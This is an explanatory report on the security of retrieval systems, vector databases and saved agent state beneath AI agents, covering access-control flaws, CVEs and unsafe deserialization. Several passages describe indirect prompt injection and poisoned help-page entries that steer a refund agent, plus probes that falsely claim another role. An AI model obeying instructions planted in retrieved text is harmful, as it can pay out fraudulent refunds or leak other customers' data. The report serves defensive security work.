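# Security of the retrieval and vector database systems beneath AI agents

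## The data systems beneath an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model writes replies and also chooses and carries out actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Training gives the model general knowledge but no access to a particular company's records, so other software has to supply them. That software stores the company's documents, finds the ones relevant to a question, keeps notes from earlier conversations and loads the model from disk. It is part of the storage, loading and serving systems that the model depends on. These systems lie below the model layer, which covers the behaviour of the model's weights and the wording of its prompts.

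Many of the flaws in these systems, such as a missing password check or a file format that can run code, are well known from web servers and ordinary databases, but their consequences are less familiar. A language model builds its answer from the text the data store returns and sometimes follows instructions in that text, so anyone who can change the store can change what the agent does for everyone who uses it.

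### A refund request

Suppose a customer of an online kitchen goods shop writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. A software firm runs the support agent for this shop and many others on shared machines.

Long before the customer writes, a program cuts the shop's refund policy, help pages and past support tickets into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model, which is a separate neural network from the one that writes the replies, turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, so that similar texts have similar lists. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) gives the length of this list as 3,072 numbers for one OpenAI embedding model and 1,024 for one of Cohere's. The program then writes each embedding to a vector database, which stores embeddings and returns those nearest to a query. The program also stores the chunk's text there,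 with metadata such as the date, the source and the shop that owns the document.

When the message about the kettle arrives, the agent embeds it with the same model and searches the database for the nearest entries. Comparing the message with every entry in a large collection would be slow, so the database keeps an index, a data structure that speeds up the search but usually causes it to miss an occasional match. Building an index takes time, so many programs save it to a file and load it at the next start. Loading some file formats is dangerous because it involves deserialization, the rebuilding of program objects from stored bytes, which can run code hidden in the file.

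The agent now gives the language model the text of the best few chunks, together with the customer's message. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (Wampler, Nielson and Seddighi, 2026) traces the standard design to Patrick Lewis and colleagues, whose system ran in a fixed order from query to retrieval to answer. An agent can depart from that order. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes an agent's run as a loop of model step, tool call and result, which ends when the model takes a step without calling a tool. For the kettle, the agent might search the refund policy, look up the order, issue the refund and send a closing reply. Arceo and Narsing also warn that agents call tools with their own credentials instead of the customer's. If the agent's account can read every order, a badly written lookup can return another customer's order.

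The agent also has a memory, which holds records that it saves and retrieves in later steps or sessions, such as a customer's preference for a refund over a replacement. Other stores keep copies of the exchange. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) follows one answer from an insurer's assistant into the session, the conversation history, the activity log and a semantic cache, and possibly into the training data for the next version. A semantic cache saves money by reusing one person's answer when someone else asks nearly the same question, so it can also reveal a claim number meant for the first person.

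Before the refund goes out, a fraud model may score the request. Its inputs, which engineers call features, might include the number of refunds the customer has had in ninety days. A feature store computes and serves these values, and its feature registry catalogues their definitions. Every model in the chain loads from a model artifact, the saved files that contain its weights, its configuration and sometimes program code. The software firm keeps the fraud model's files, and perhaps the embedding model's, on its own servers. If the firm rents its language model over the internet, the provider holds that model's files.

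### What the ranking measures

The usual measure of nearness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For two lists of numbers *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The fraction is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

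Real embeddings have too many dimensions to draw, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the customer's message has the embedding (1, 0), and the database holds three entries. Every embedding here has length 1, so dividing by the lengths doesn't change the dot product. The top entry is (0.8, 0.6), whose length is 1 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its dot product with the message is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.

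| Stored vector | Text behind it | Similarity to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | A false refund rule that an outsider slipped into the help pages | 0.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | A private ticket from another shop | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | This shop's delivery times | 0 |

A search for the best two entries returns the false rule and the private ticket. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula includes neither an entry's author nor the list of people who may read it.

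Arceo and Narsing call this the relevance-authorization gap, and they propose that the search return an entry only if it is relevant enough and a policy permits the user to read it. They tested this on three invented departments with 100 documents each, using 300 probes in which a member of one department asked for another's material. Without the policy check, 98 to 100% of the probes returned at least one forbidden chunk, and with it none did. Because the probes were designed to request forbidden text, these results don't show how often leaks happen in ordinary use, and the two researchers work on the system they tested. The mechanism is hard to dispute, though. They also tried 90 probes with manipulative wording, such as a false claim to a different role. Between 62 and 80% succeeded without the check and none succeeded with it, because the check runs before the model sees any text and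 the wording of a request can't affect it.

### Who may read an entry

Security engineers distinguish authentication from authorization. NIST, the US standards agency, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. It uses authorization for both the permission a system grants to that identity and the act of granting it. Tenant isolation is authorization between customers who share an installation. Each shop is a tenant, and its searches should never reach another shop's tickets.

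A system can get authentication right and still fail at authorization. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes this failure in a memory service whose agents belonged to groups called fleets. The service correctly identified an agent whose trust level was too low to read other fleets' records, but returned one of those records when the agent requested it by its identifier. When the same service was tested on search, about 44% of probes from the wrong fleet returned the restricted record, while a seventh of probes from the right fleet missed it.

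Security depends heavily on where the system checks permissions, and Darapaneni and colleagues compare three arrangements. An operator can keep a separate collection for each tenant, which isolates data best but means maintaining many collections. The database can filter on ownership metadata as it searches, which works well until permissions change and someone has to rewrite the labels on every chunk. Or the application can search everything and remove forbidden chunks from the results. They rate this last design the weakest because the database has already returned the text, so a single faulty filter exposes it.

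Filtering after the search also loses relevant chunks. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many results as they needed, then removed other tenants' chunks. Nothing leaked, but the share of the right chunks that remained fell from 100% in a collection of 100 to 0.2% in one of 50,000, because other tenants' text had filled the list before the filter ran.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defences, also favours early checks. It urges caution about letting a model decide who may read what. One such filter, which inferred access from a user's role, had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed rule. F1 penalises both wrong grants and wrong refusals.

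### Purpose-built databases and extensions

A database's type partly determines whether it can do the filtering itself. Wanger sorts the products into two groups. Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus and Chroma are purpose-built for storing and searching vectors. The second group adds vector search to software that a company already has. The best-known example is pgvector, an extension to the relational database PostgreSQL, and *Towards Reliable Vector Database Management Systems* (2025) lists Redis and MongoDB among other general databases that now offer vector search. Wanger also puts FAISS in this group, although it is a code library with no server or user accounts of its own, so any access control has to come from the program around it.

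An extension stores the embedding as another column in an ordinary table. *Building An Integrated Vector Database System in PostgreSQL* (2026) explains that a single query can then rank rows by similarity and restrict them by category, date or any other column. The database's existing accounts and permissions are also available, including row-level security, which makes the database engine hide rows from users who are not allowed to see them. However, *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that extensions can lack functions that purpose-built systems have, and that pgvector does not always choose the best way to combine a filter with a search.

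The size of an extension's safety advantage is less clear than some of its advocates suggest. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, write that vector databases have no native access control model. They report that a design with separate stores leaked on 0.2% of 1,000 queries, compared with none for PostgreSQL with row-level filtering. But they ran both designs inside PostgreSQL and simulated the filter bugs, so the 0.2% reflects the bugs they chose to model, not measurements of Pinecone or Qdrant. Wanger gives a better-supported account of today's products, using vendors' documentation to list authentication and role-based permissions for all five purpose-built ones. The older reputation for lacking access control has a basis, since Darapaneni and colleagues recall that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication.

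### What an attacker may control

Attacks on these systems differ in whether the attacker controls the content the model reads, the queries the database runs, or the code the server runs.

An attacker may be able to control some of the content an agent retrieves just by sending in a support ticket that the shop later adds to its collection. The ticket may contain a false fact or an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction that the model follows as if its user had given it. This can happen even when the database is working correctly. The damage depends on the model's judgement and the tools it can use, so an agent that can issue refunds can do more damage than one that only answers questions.

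An attacker gains control of queries through query injection, which uses input that changes the structure of a database query instead of serving only as a value in it. For example, if an application is meant to search one shop's documents for a customer's words, the altered query might search every shop's documents or delete them. The database account's permissions limit what the altered query can do. The attack may not involve the language model at all.

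Remote code execution (RCE) is an attacker's ability to run their own code on someone else's machine over a network. It usually gives the attacker the same access as the server process. On a retrieval server, that can include the stored text, the passwords for neighbouring systems and the ability to return any search result the attacker chooses. Careful prompts and a well-behaved model do not protect against this, because the attack takes place in the software beneath them.

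Guidance for AI developers has focused mostly on content. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025), an entry in a risk list from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, covers leaks between users, recovery of text from embeddings, poisoned documents and changes in the model's behaviour. It does not include code running on the database server as a risk. Vector and embedding weaknesses rank ninth of ten in the 2026 edition of the list, according to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* (2026).

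Attacks also differ in what the attacker does with the access. Reading a system breaks its confidentiality, as when a thief copies the shop's tickets. Altering it breaks its integrity, as when someone rewrites the refund policy so that the agent pays out on every claim. Disabling it breaks its availability, as when someone wipes the index, so the search fails and the agent has to answer without the policy. Many flaws allow only one of these, such as the flaw that let the memory service give out records it should have withheld.

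### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Most publicly known software flaws have an entry in a shared catalogue, CVE. The CVE Program's *About CVE* page sets out the principle of one record for each vulnerability, so that people in different organisations know they are discussing the same problem. Numbering authorities, often the software's own makers, assign the numbers and publish the descriptions. A flaw qualifies only if it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability.

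Many entries carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In its current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The scores that NIST publishes in its National Vulnerability Database rate only the properties of the flaw itself. CVSS has further metrics for a particular organisation's circumstances, but NIST does not fill those in and could hardly do so. A critical flaw may threaten nobody if it is on a disconnected test machine full of invented documents, while a medium one could expose every ticket the kitchen shop has received.

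Some scores also reflect missing information. When a maker announces a flaw but withholds the details, NIST assumes the worst case, and it gives a flaw with no published details a 10.0. A flaw without a NIST score can still be harmful. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST (2026) began analysing only some entries and stopped routinely adding its own score where the numbering authority had already given one. It still lists the entries it has set aside, and concedes that some may have a significant impact on affected systems.

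## Access control failures in vector database servers

A vector database usually runs as a server that other programs reach over a network. Each kind of request, such as searching, adding entries or making a backup, has its own address on the server, called an endpoint. Before acting on a request, the server should check who sent it and whether the sender is allowed to make it. If the request involves a file, the server should also check that the file is in a folder set aside for such requests.

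Public records show four kinds of access control failure in vector database servers. The operator may leave authentication off. Authentication may be on, but an endpoint may bypass it. The server may identify the sender correctly but let a low-privilege account do something only an administrator should. Or the sender may be allowed to upload or back up a file, but the server handles the file's location unsafely. Setting a password fixes the first failure but not the second.

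### Authentication switched off

Vector database servers can be left open to unauthorized access even without a software bug. According to the cloud security firm Orca Security, many vector databases began as tools for experiments on a developer's own machine and ship with authentication disabled. Developers are supposed to enable it before production use but often don't.

Orca's researchers found several databases on the open internet that required no login. They contained medical records, national ID numbers, cloud access keys and employees' facial recognition data. One held a company's support tickets, in which customers had pasted working passwords for other services, and the researchers used them to sign in to the customers' accounts. Orca compares the situation to 2017, when tens of thousands of MongoDB databases were open to the internet for much the same reasons.

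In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) put less of the blame on careless operators and argue that AI server software often assumes a trusted network, which the operator must provide. Their examples come from related software. Ollama, a program that runs language models, accepts connections from any network the machine is on when it is set up for several users in the documented way. Ray, which spreads computing work over many machines, has a control panel with no login by design. An operator who follows such instructions can still end up with an open server.

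### Endpoints that skip the login

Enabling authentication protects only the endpoints that the developers connected to it. Three flaws in Milvus, an open-source vector database, became public between November 2025 and August 2026, and each let attackers without credentials bypass authentication.

The earliest flaw, CVE-2025-64513, was in Milvus's proxy, which receives requests from other programs. *CVE-2025-64513* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how an attacker with no account could gain full administrative access and read, change or delete data. The security firm Averlon's *CVE-2025-64513* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3. Operators who couldn't upgrade at once could have a gateway remove one header, a labelled field, from every incoming request, which suggests Milvus was trusting a value the sender could set.

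CVE-2026-26190 is a flaw in Milvus involving port 9091, which the database uses for management and performance metrics. According to *CVE-2026-26190* in NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the port also exposed the full programming interface for handling data and credentials without authentication. A debugging function on the same port required a token, but the default token was predictable. *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* in OSV, an open database of flaws in open-source software, adds that the interface stayed open even when the operator had enabled authentication on the main ports, and that the debugging function could be used to stop the service or write files, possibly leading to remote code execution. OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026) lists a severity score of 9.8.

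The February 2026 releases fixed those faults but did not secure the whole port. CVE-2026-69111, disclosed in August, affects a function for shutting down parts of the server, which also required no login. An attacker without a login could use this flaw to stop searches but not to read or alter data, and its severity scores are lower. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-69111* (2026) gives 8.7 under CVSS version 4.0 and 7.5 under version 3.

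It is unclear whether a fixed version of Milvus has been released. OSV's *CVE-2026-69111* (2026), last modified on August 12, links to two proposed changes to Milvus's code, but its description doesn't name a fixed release. The description lists versions through 2.6.22, as well as version 3.0.0, as affected, but the entry's version list for automated scanners marks 2.6.22 as the fix. OSV's software extracted that list from the description and apparently misread it, so a scanner that relies on the list could report a vulnerable server as safe. Until Milvus's own release notes confirm which versions are fixed, it is safer to treat 2.6.22 and 3.0.0 as vulnerable and close port 9091 to everything except the machines that monitor the database.

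### A read-only account that could write

Qdrant, another open-source vector database, can give an account read-only access, which suits an agent that only searches. In CVE-2026-25628, however, an endpoint for changing the server's logging settings accepted requests from read-only accounts and let the caller choose the log file's location. A read-only user could therefore add text to arbitrary files on the server.

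This flaw combines weak authorization with unsafe file handling, and both needed fixing. Letting only administrators change the logging settings would not stop someone with a stolen administrator key from writing outside the log folder. A read-only account could still tamper with the logs if the server restricted where they were written but not who could change the settings.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25628* (2026) scores the flaw 8.5. The score reflects an attack that is difficult to carry out but could cause serious harm, including beyond the database. GitLab lists 1.15.6 as the fixed version, while OSV's *CVE-2026-25628* (2026) lists 1.16.0. Upgrading to 1.16.0 or later satisfies both.

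### File handling behind a valid login

Databases need to read and write files for features such as backups. Qdrant, for example, can save a collection as a snapshot that an operator can restore later. This file access can expose a server to path traversal, in which a file name leads the program outside the folder it is supposed to use. NVD records such a flaw, CVE-2024-3078, in Qdrant's snapshot functions. Requiring a login limits who can attempt the attack, but a logged-in user could still supply a malicious file name.

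CVE-2024-3829 was more serious because it let an attacker upload arbitrary files to the server's disk and use them to run code. Qdrant fixed it by confining uploads to a dedicated folder. The company argued in *Response to CVE-2024-3829* (Chaffee, 2024) that the flaw did not materially affect its cloud service. The cloud's filesystem was read-only, so an attacker could not write files to it, and authentication was on by default, which kept unauthenticated users from reaching the upload function. At worst, Chaffee wrote, a customer could crash a cluster, which customers could already do by uploading more vectors than fit in memory.

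The argument is plausible, though it comes from a company with an interest in reassuring its customers. A database must be able to write its data to some part of the disk, and Chaffee does not discuss what an attacker could do there.

Still, the comparison shows how much configuration matters. If a self-hosted server runs the same release with no key and a writable disk, anyone who can reach it over the network might be able to run code on it. Both installations have the same published score, so an operator deciding how quickly to upgrade also needs to know who can reach the endpoint, what login it requires and which files the server process can change.

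| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Affected versions | Fixed in | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milvus CVE-2025-64513 | Network access to the proxy | Before the fixes | 2.4.24, 2.5.21, 2.6.5 | INCIBE |
| Milvus CVE-2026-26190 | Network access to port 9091 | Before the fixes | 2.5.27, 2.6.10 | NVD |
| Milvus CVE-2026-69111 | Network access to port 9091 | Through 2.6.22, and 3.0.0 | No release named | OSV |
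| Qdrant CVE-2024-3078 | Access to the snapshot functions | Up to 1.6.1; 1.7.0 to 1.7.4; 1.8.0 to 1.8.2 | 1.8.3 | NVD |
| Qdrant CVE-2024-3829 | Access to file uploads | Before 1.9.0 | 1.9.0 | Chaffee |
| Qdrant CVE-2026-25628 | Read-only access | From 1.9.3 | 1.15.6 or 1.16.0 (records differ) | GitLab, OSV |

### PostgreSQL and its vector extensions

None of the three Milvus flaws required an account, whereas the PostgreSQL flaws described here generally require a database login. That requirement helps protect companies that store embeddings in PostgreSQL through pgvector, but events in November 2026 showed how much an attacker can do after getting a login.

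The PostgreSQL Global Development Group released fixes for 52 vulnerabilities on November 12, up from 28 in its August 2026 release. Pogorelec (2026), in *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14*, counts 32 with a severity score of 8.8. Most of the flaws that allow code execution are memory errors or type confusion, in which the database handles a value as the wrong kind of data.

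Six days later, Zheng Yu of the security firm Depthfirst published demonstrations of such attacks that needed little or no database access. According to The Hacker News' *Researcher Demonstrates Database RCE Exploits Affecting PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle* (2026), Yu used a PostgreSQL account that could not read any application tables. PostgreSQL lets accounts create temporary tables by default, and Yu used this to reach a type-confusion flaw, CVE-2026-116331, and run code as the operating system user that runs the database. Yu reported similar results on MySQL and ClickHouse, and an attack on Oracle Database that needed no account. All the flaws have fixes, and nobody has seen them used in a real attack.

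Yu explains that a database's permissions control which tables an account may use, but every query also passes through a large body of C and C++ code that reads, plans and runs it. A memory error in that code can give an attacker control of the server, whatever the table permissions are. If the software firm from the refund example kept all its shops' tickets in one PostgreSQL server, a stolen login for one shop could expose every shop's tickets. Oracle, which makes MySQL, rated the MySQL flaw as requiring high privileges, but Yu used an account that could only create temporary tables, which casts doubt on that rating.

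Some flaws with lower severity scores may matter more to a shared retrieval system. CVE-2026-116311, which scores 5.4 in the PostgreSQL Global Development Group's November 2026 notice, let users remove some row-security rules from tables they didn't own. Those rules may be the only thing separating one customer's documents from another's.

OSV's *CVE-2026-3172* (2026) describes a buffer overflow in pgvector versions 0.6.0 to 0.8.1, in which the program writes past the end of its allocated memory. A database user could exploit it to read data from other tables or crash the server, and its severity score is 8.1. The error was in the code that builds an HNSW index, a graph that links each vector to its near neighbours. *CVE-2026-3172* (2026) from EDB, a company that sells PostgreSQL products, adds that the flaw occurs only when several worker processes build the index together. A later flaw,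 described in OSV's *CVE-2026-18022*, could allow code execution in versions before 0.8.6, but only on 32-bit systems, which few servers still use.

An operator therefore has to keep both PostgreSQL and pgvector current. Version 0.8.2 of pgvector fixed the HNSW flaw, but *pgvector 0.8.2 and the trouble with parallel HNSW* warns that some PostgreSQL hosting companies lag new versions by weeks. Updating PostgreSQL can also require rebuilding pgvector, which is written in C. *CVE-2026-6460* (Bailey, 2026) reports that operators need to rebuild C extensions after the November release. PostgreSQL 14 received its last fixes in that release, so anyone still running it will have to move to a newer version.

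### Databases reachable from the internet

There is no good public estimate of how many vector databases are reachable from the internet. The clearest figure covers only Chroma, not Milvus, Qdrant or Weaviate. TrendAI Research identified 2,500 exposed Chroma servers between September and December 2025, according to FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed*, a secondhand account of the research. Some of those servers may require a password, so the figure is not a count of open databases.

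Legit Security's earlier investigation, *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services*, examined publicly accessible vector databases and tools for building language-model applications. OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems*, an AI-written summary from August 2024, reports that hundreds of servers of both kinds were leaking data such as emails and financial records, and that most have since been secured. The summary does not separate the databases from the other servers. Orca's undated investigation confirms that open databases exist on several products but gives no total.

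Studies of other AI services, or of AI endpoints in general, report much larger numbers. Hammouchi and Lenzini cite a study of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services, many without authentication. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that Mysterium VPN researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in a survey published that September, only 2% of them behind a web login. Neither figure is a count of vector databases, but both suggest that weak defaults are common in AI software generally.

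Exposed servers are found quickly. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran a honeypot, a decoy that records visitors' activity, for eight weeks from May to July 2026. It imitated Qdrant along with model servers and other AI services. The first probes arrived within hours, and the decoy recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in total. Most of the requests were not determined attacks on a database. Many of the addresses belonged to known scanning services, and 71% of them all sent only one request. Requests for a list of models or a server's front page, the two most common kinds, made up 64% of the traffic. The researchers present the deployment as a test of their tool, and a single decoy can't show how often attackers target Qdrant.

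### A study of 1,671 bug fixes

The largest study of bugs in vector databases doesn't show how often access control fails compared with other faults. In *Toward Understanding Bugs in Vector Database Management Systems* (2025), Xie, Hou and colleagues read 1,671 code changes from 15 open-source systems and confirmed 1,463 bugs. Incorrect behaviour, such as wrong or missing search results, accounted for 57.3%, and crashes for 15.1%.

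The method favours reliability problems. The researchers selected changes whose titles or labels contained words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix", but not terms such as "security", "vulnerability" or "authentication", so they would have missed a security repair with a neutral title. For Milvus and Vespa, the two largest projects, they took only the 412 most recent matching changes from each. Several of the 15 systems are code libraries like FAISS, which cannot have login flaws. The researchers sorted symptoms into crashes, incorrect behaviour, slowness, failed installation and faulty logs or documentation, with no separate category for leaks of one customer's text to another.

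Permission problems caused 25.6% of the 125 bugs in the part of the software that handles clients' requests. That is about 32 bugs, or roughly 2% of all the bugs studied, and it includes errors that locked out legitimate users. Access control is still important despite the low count, because one unprotected endpoint can matter more than hundreds of wrong search results.

The study is still of some use to a security team. Storage problems accounted for 40.7% of Qdrant's bugs, which Xie and colleagues attribute to its custom storage system, including the snapshot code. CVE-2024-3078 was also in the snapshot code. But the sample contained only 27 Qdrant bugs, so this is only a hint about where to look.

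*Towards Reliable Vector Database Management Systems* counts 13 reported vulnerabilities for Milvus, eight for Qdrant, three for Weaviate and two for Chroma. These counts don't show which product is safest, because a widely used project whose code many people examine may have more reported flaws than a neglected one.

### Isolation, defaults and permissions

Network isolation uses firewall rules or a private network to let only the machines that need the database connect to it. It would have kept strangers on the internet from reaching the open databases that Orca found or exploiting any of the three Milvus flaws. It works especially well for port 9091, the management port, because applications don't need that port to search Milvus. The proxy is harder to isolate because the application must reach it, so an attacker who had taken over the application's machine could still have exploited CVE-2025-64513.

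Secure defaults protect operators who never change the settings. If every vector database required a login when first installed, Orca's researchers could not have entered many of the open ones. A login requirement would not have stopped the Milvus attacks, because the vulnerable endpoints bypassed it. A management port that accepts connections only from the same machine by default would have helped there. Making the filesystem read-only by default, as Qdrant's cloud does, limits the damage from undiscovered upload flaws.

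Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do with a stolen account or key. NVD's *CVE-2026-24477* describes a flaw in AnythingLLM, an application that lets people chat with their documents. Versions before 1.10.0 could reveal the key to the application's Qdrant database to anyone, without a login, and that key gave full access. A read-only key would still have exposed the documents, but it should have prevented a stranger from changing them. AnythingLLM has to write to the database when it adds documents, so a safer design would use one key for adding documents and a separate read-only key for searching them.

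However, CVE-2026-25628 showed that a read-only key limits access only if the server enforces it. An operator can add a limit outside the database's control by running the server under an operating system account that can write only to the database's own folders. This would have greatly reduced the damage from both of Qdrant's file-writing flaws, although an attacker could still have harmed the stored data.

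The same approach helps with PostgreSQL. An account that only searches embeddings rarely needs to create temporary tables, and an administrator can revoke that right. Doing so would have blocked the route Yu demonstrated, provided the account could not create objects anywhere else. The server would still have needed the November update, because other accounts could have reached the same flaw.

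## Saved indexes and agent state that run code when loaded

An attacker who can't break into a database server may still be able to change a file that an agent's program loads. These programs save indexes, conversation histories and half-finished tasks to files, and deserializing some of those files can run an attacker's code.

### Why a pickle can run code

A program's working data often combines several types of object. A support ticket in memory, for example, might be a Python object that contains a date, a customer record and a list of replies. Deserialization has to rebuild all of these and connect them correctly.

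Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved objects. Most create simple values, such as numbers or text. Others name a function for Python to call, because some objects can't be rebuilt any other way. Whoever writes the file chooses the function, and the format allows harmful ones. Python calls the function while loading the file, so checking the objects afterwards is too late.

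JSON, a common text format for data, has no instruction for calling a function. It holds only text, numbers, true or false values, lists and named fields. A file of plain numerical arrays holds even less. A bug in the code that reads these formats can still crash a program or corrupt its memory. The formats also stop being safe if the program treats part of the data as a description of an object to build.

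Developers like pickle because it saves almost any Python object with very little work. Some model files and the registry of Feast, a feature store, also use it.

### LangChain's FAISS loader

FAISS, the search library, works only with numbers. If the kitchen shop's agent searches a FAISS index for the message about the kettle, FAISS returns a list of positions, such as entry 17 and entry 402. The program needs the text of those entries, so a framework built around FAISS keeps a store of document records and a table that links each position to a record.

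LangChain, a popular framework for building language-model applications, saves the numerical index, the document records and the table linking them. Its first save feature wrote the index with FAISS's own functions, according to SemanticDiff's *add faiss local saving/loading (#676)*. FAISS has no format for the document records, and LangChain used pickle for them. LangChain also offers a function that rebuilds all three from a single block of bytes.

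CVE-2024-5998 is a flaw in that function, which unpickled whatever bytes it received. The flaw doesn't give an attacker access to the victim's storage, so the attacker must find another way to supply or alter those bytes, then wait for the victim's program to load them. Protect AI, a security firm, describes an attacker who prepares the data and gives it to a victim.

The fix requires developers to turn on an option called "allow dangerous deserialization", which is off by default, before the function will load anything. LangChain's *allow_dangerous_deserialization* explains that the option permits loading with pickle, and warns that data altered by an attacker can run code on the machine that loads it.

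This protects developers who didn't know that loading an index could run code. It doesn't make the file safer, because LangChain doesn't inspect the contents when the option is on. A developer who wants to reload an index through this function has to turn the option on, even if the application created the index itself. The program will then also load a malicious replacement, so its safety depends on who can write to the place where the index is stored.

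### How one flaw scored both 5.2 and 7.8

Huntr, a bug bounty platform, originally gave the flaw a severity score of 5.2, which is medium, according to MITRE's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in langchain-ai/langchain* (2024). OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5998* (2024) shows that a second score of 7.8 appeared in the flaw's history in July 2025, ten months after publication. Aqua Security's *CVE-2024-5998* (2024) attributes the higher score to NVD.

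Under version 3 of CVSS, the score for a flaw like this is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. Impact measures the damage. Exploitability measures how easily an attacker can cause it:

exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × interaction

| Assumption | 5.2 score | 7.8 score |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Physical (0.20) | Local (0.55) |
| Complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
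| Privileges | Low-level account (0.62) | None (0.85) |
| Interaction | Another person must act (0.62) | Another person must act (0.62) |
| Exploitability | 0.487 | 1.835 |
| Impact | 4.701 | 5.873 |

If huntr had used NVD's assumptions about access and privileges but kept its own estimate of the damage, the score would have been 6.6 (1.835 + 4.701 = 6.536, rounded up). The rest of the gap comes from NVD's view that an attacker could alter data and disrupt the system as severely as they could leak its secrets.

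NVD's assumptions are easier to defend. Physical access means the attacker has to touch the machine, which doesn't fit an attack that arrives in a file. Local access is the usual choice for a malicious file that somebody has to open. But an application that fetches its index from shared online storage may be open to attack over a network, and changing local access to network access would raise NVD's score to 8.8. OSV's *GHSA-f2jm-rw3h-6phg* (2024) lists a third score, 8.4, which is based on network access but uses CVSS version 4, which has a different formula.

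### The same flaw in mem0 and Langflow

Two other products turned out to have much the same problem in 2026. One was mem0, which gives agents long-term memory and can store it in a FAISS index. In CVE-2026-7597, mem0 used pickle to load the records stored alongside the index. According to Safety's *PyPI* (2026), an attacker who can influence the saved FAISS data could run code with the mem0 process's privileges. A working exploit is public.

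INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7597* (2026) lists scores of 2.1, 6.3 and 6.5 for the mem0 flaw under three versions of CVSS. An operator who saw only the lowest score could easily put off the upgrade.

The other product was IBM Langflow Desktop, an application for building language-model workflows. Its FAISS component allowed dangerous deserialization by default, whereas LangChain now requires users to turn it on themselves. IBM (2026) disclosed the flaw as CVE-2026-3357 and said that a logged-in attacker could upload a malicious pickle file, have the component load it and run code with the backend service's privileges. The only remedy IBM offers is upgrading. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3357* (2026) lists the affected product as Langflow, so people who run it in other forms should check their version too.

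IBM scored the Langflow flaw 8.8, while the mem0 flaw has a score of 6.3. Both scores assume a network attacker who has a low-privilege account and needs no help from anyone else. They differ only because the estimated damage is high for Langflow and low for mem0. Since both flaws let an attacker run code, the low estimate for mem0 is hard to justify.

### Checkpoints and caches

Agents also save their own progress. Suppose the kitchen shop requires a manager to approve large refunds. The agent looks up the order, prepares the refund and stops. LangGraph, an agent framework from the makers of LangChain, can then save a checkpoint, which is a record of the agent's messages and intermediate results. When the manager approves the refund hours later, a program loads the checkpoint and the agent continues.

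A checkpoint can contain Python objects that JSON cannot represent. LangGraph's serializer, the code that turns objects into bytes and back, stores a description of each of these objects and rebuilds the object from it. Rebuilding objects this way brings back some of pickle's risk of running malicious code when data is loaded.

LangGraph normally saved checkpoints in msgpack, a compact binary format, but could fall back to a "json" mode. CVE-2025-64439 is a flaw in which loading data saved in that mode could run code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) describes an attacker who causes the application to save malicious data in "json" mode, which requires less access than editing the checkpoint database. OSV's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.4. Version 3.0 of the checkpoint library stopped rebuilding custom objects saved in that mode.

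Three related flaws followed in 2026. The first, CVE-2026-27794, was in LangGraph's cache, which stores results so that an agent doesn't have to repeat a step. The cache could fall back to pickle for values that msgpack couldn't serialize. OSV's *CVE-2026-27794* (2026) notes that caching is off by default and that the attacker must be able to write to the cache.

CVE-2026-28277 concerned msgpack checkpoints, which could also rebuild dangerous objects. Scanners treat LangGraph 1.0.10 as the fixed release, but it doesn't block these objects by default. According to GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), it still rebuilds types outside its list and only logs a warning, unless the operator turns on strict mode or supplies a list of permitted types. An operator could therefore upgrade and get a clean scan while the program still loads the same malicious checkpoint.

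The third, CVE-2026-48775, was another flaw in rebuilding objects from JSON. It affected the default serializer in all the checkpoint stores LangGraph supplies, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026). The fix limited how the serializer can construct objects. The two checkpoint flaws from 2026 both have a score of 6.8, and LangGraph's maintainers know of no real attacks that used either.

### Ordinary data mistaken for a saved object

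LangChain had a related flaw, CVE-2025-68664, that an attacker could exploit without accessing storage. When LangChain saves one of its own objects as JSON, it adds a reserved marker so that it can recognise the object later. The saving functions didn't check whether user data contained the same marker. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) explains that LangChain would load data containing the marker as if it were a saved object.

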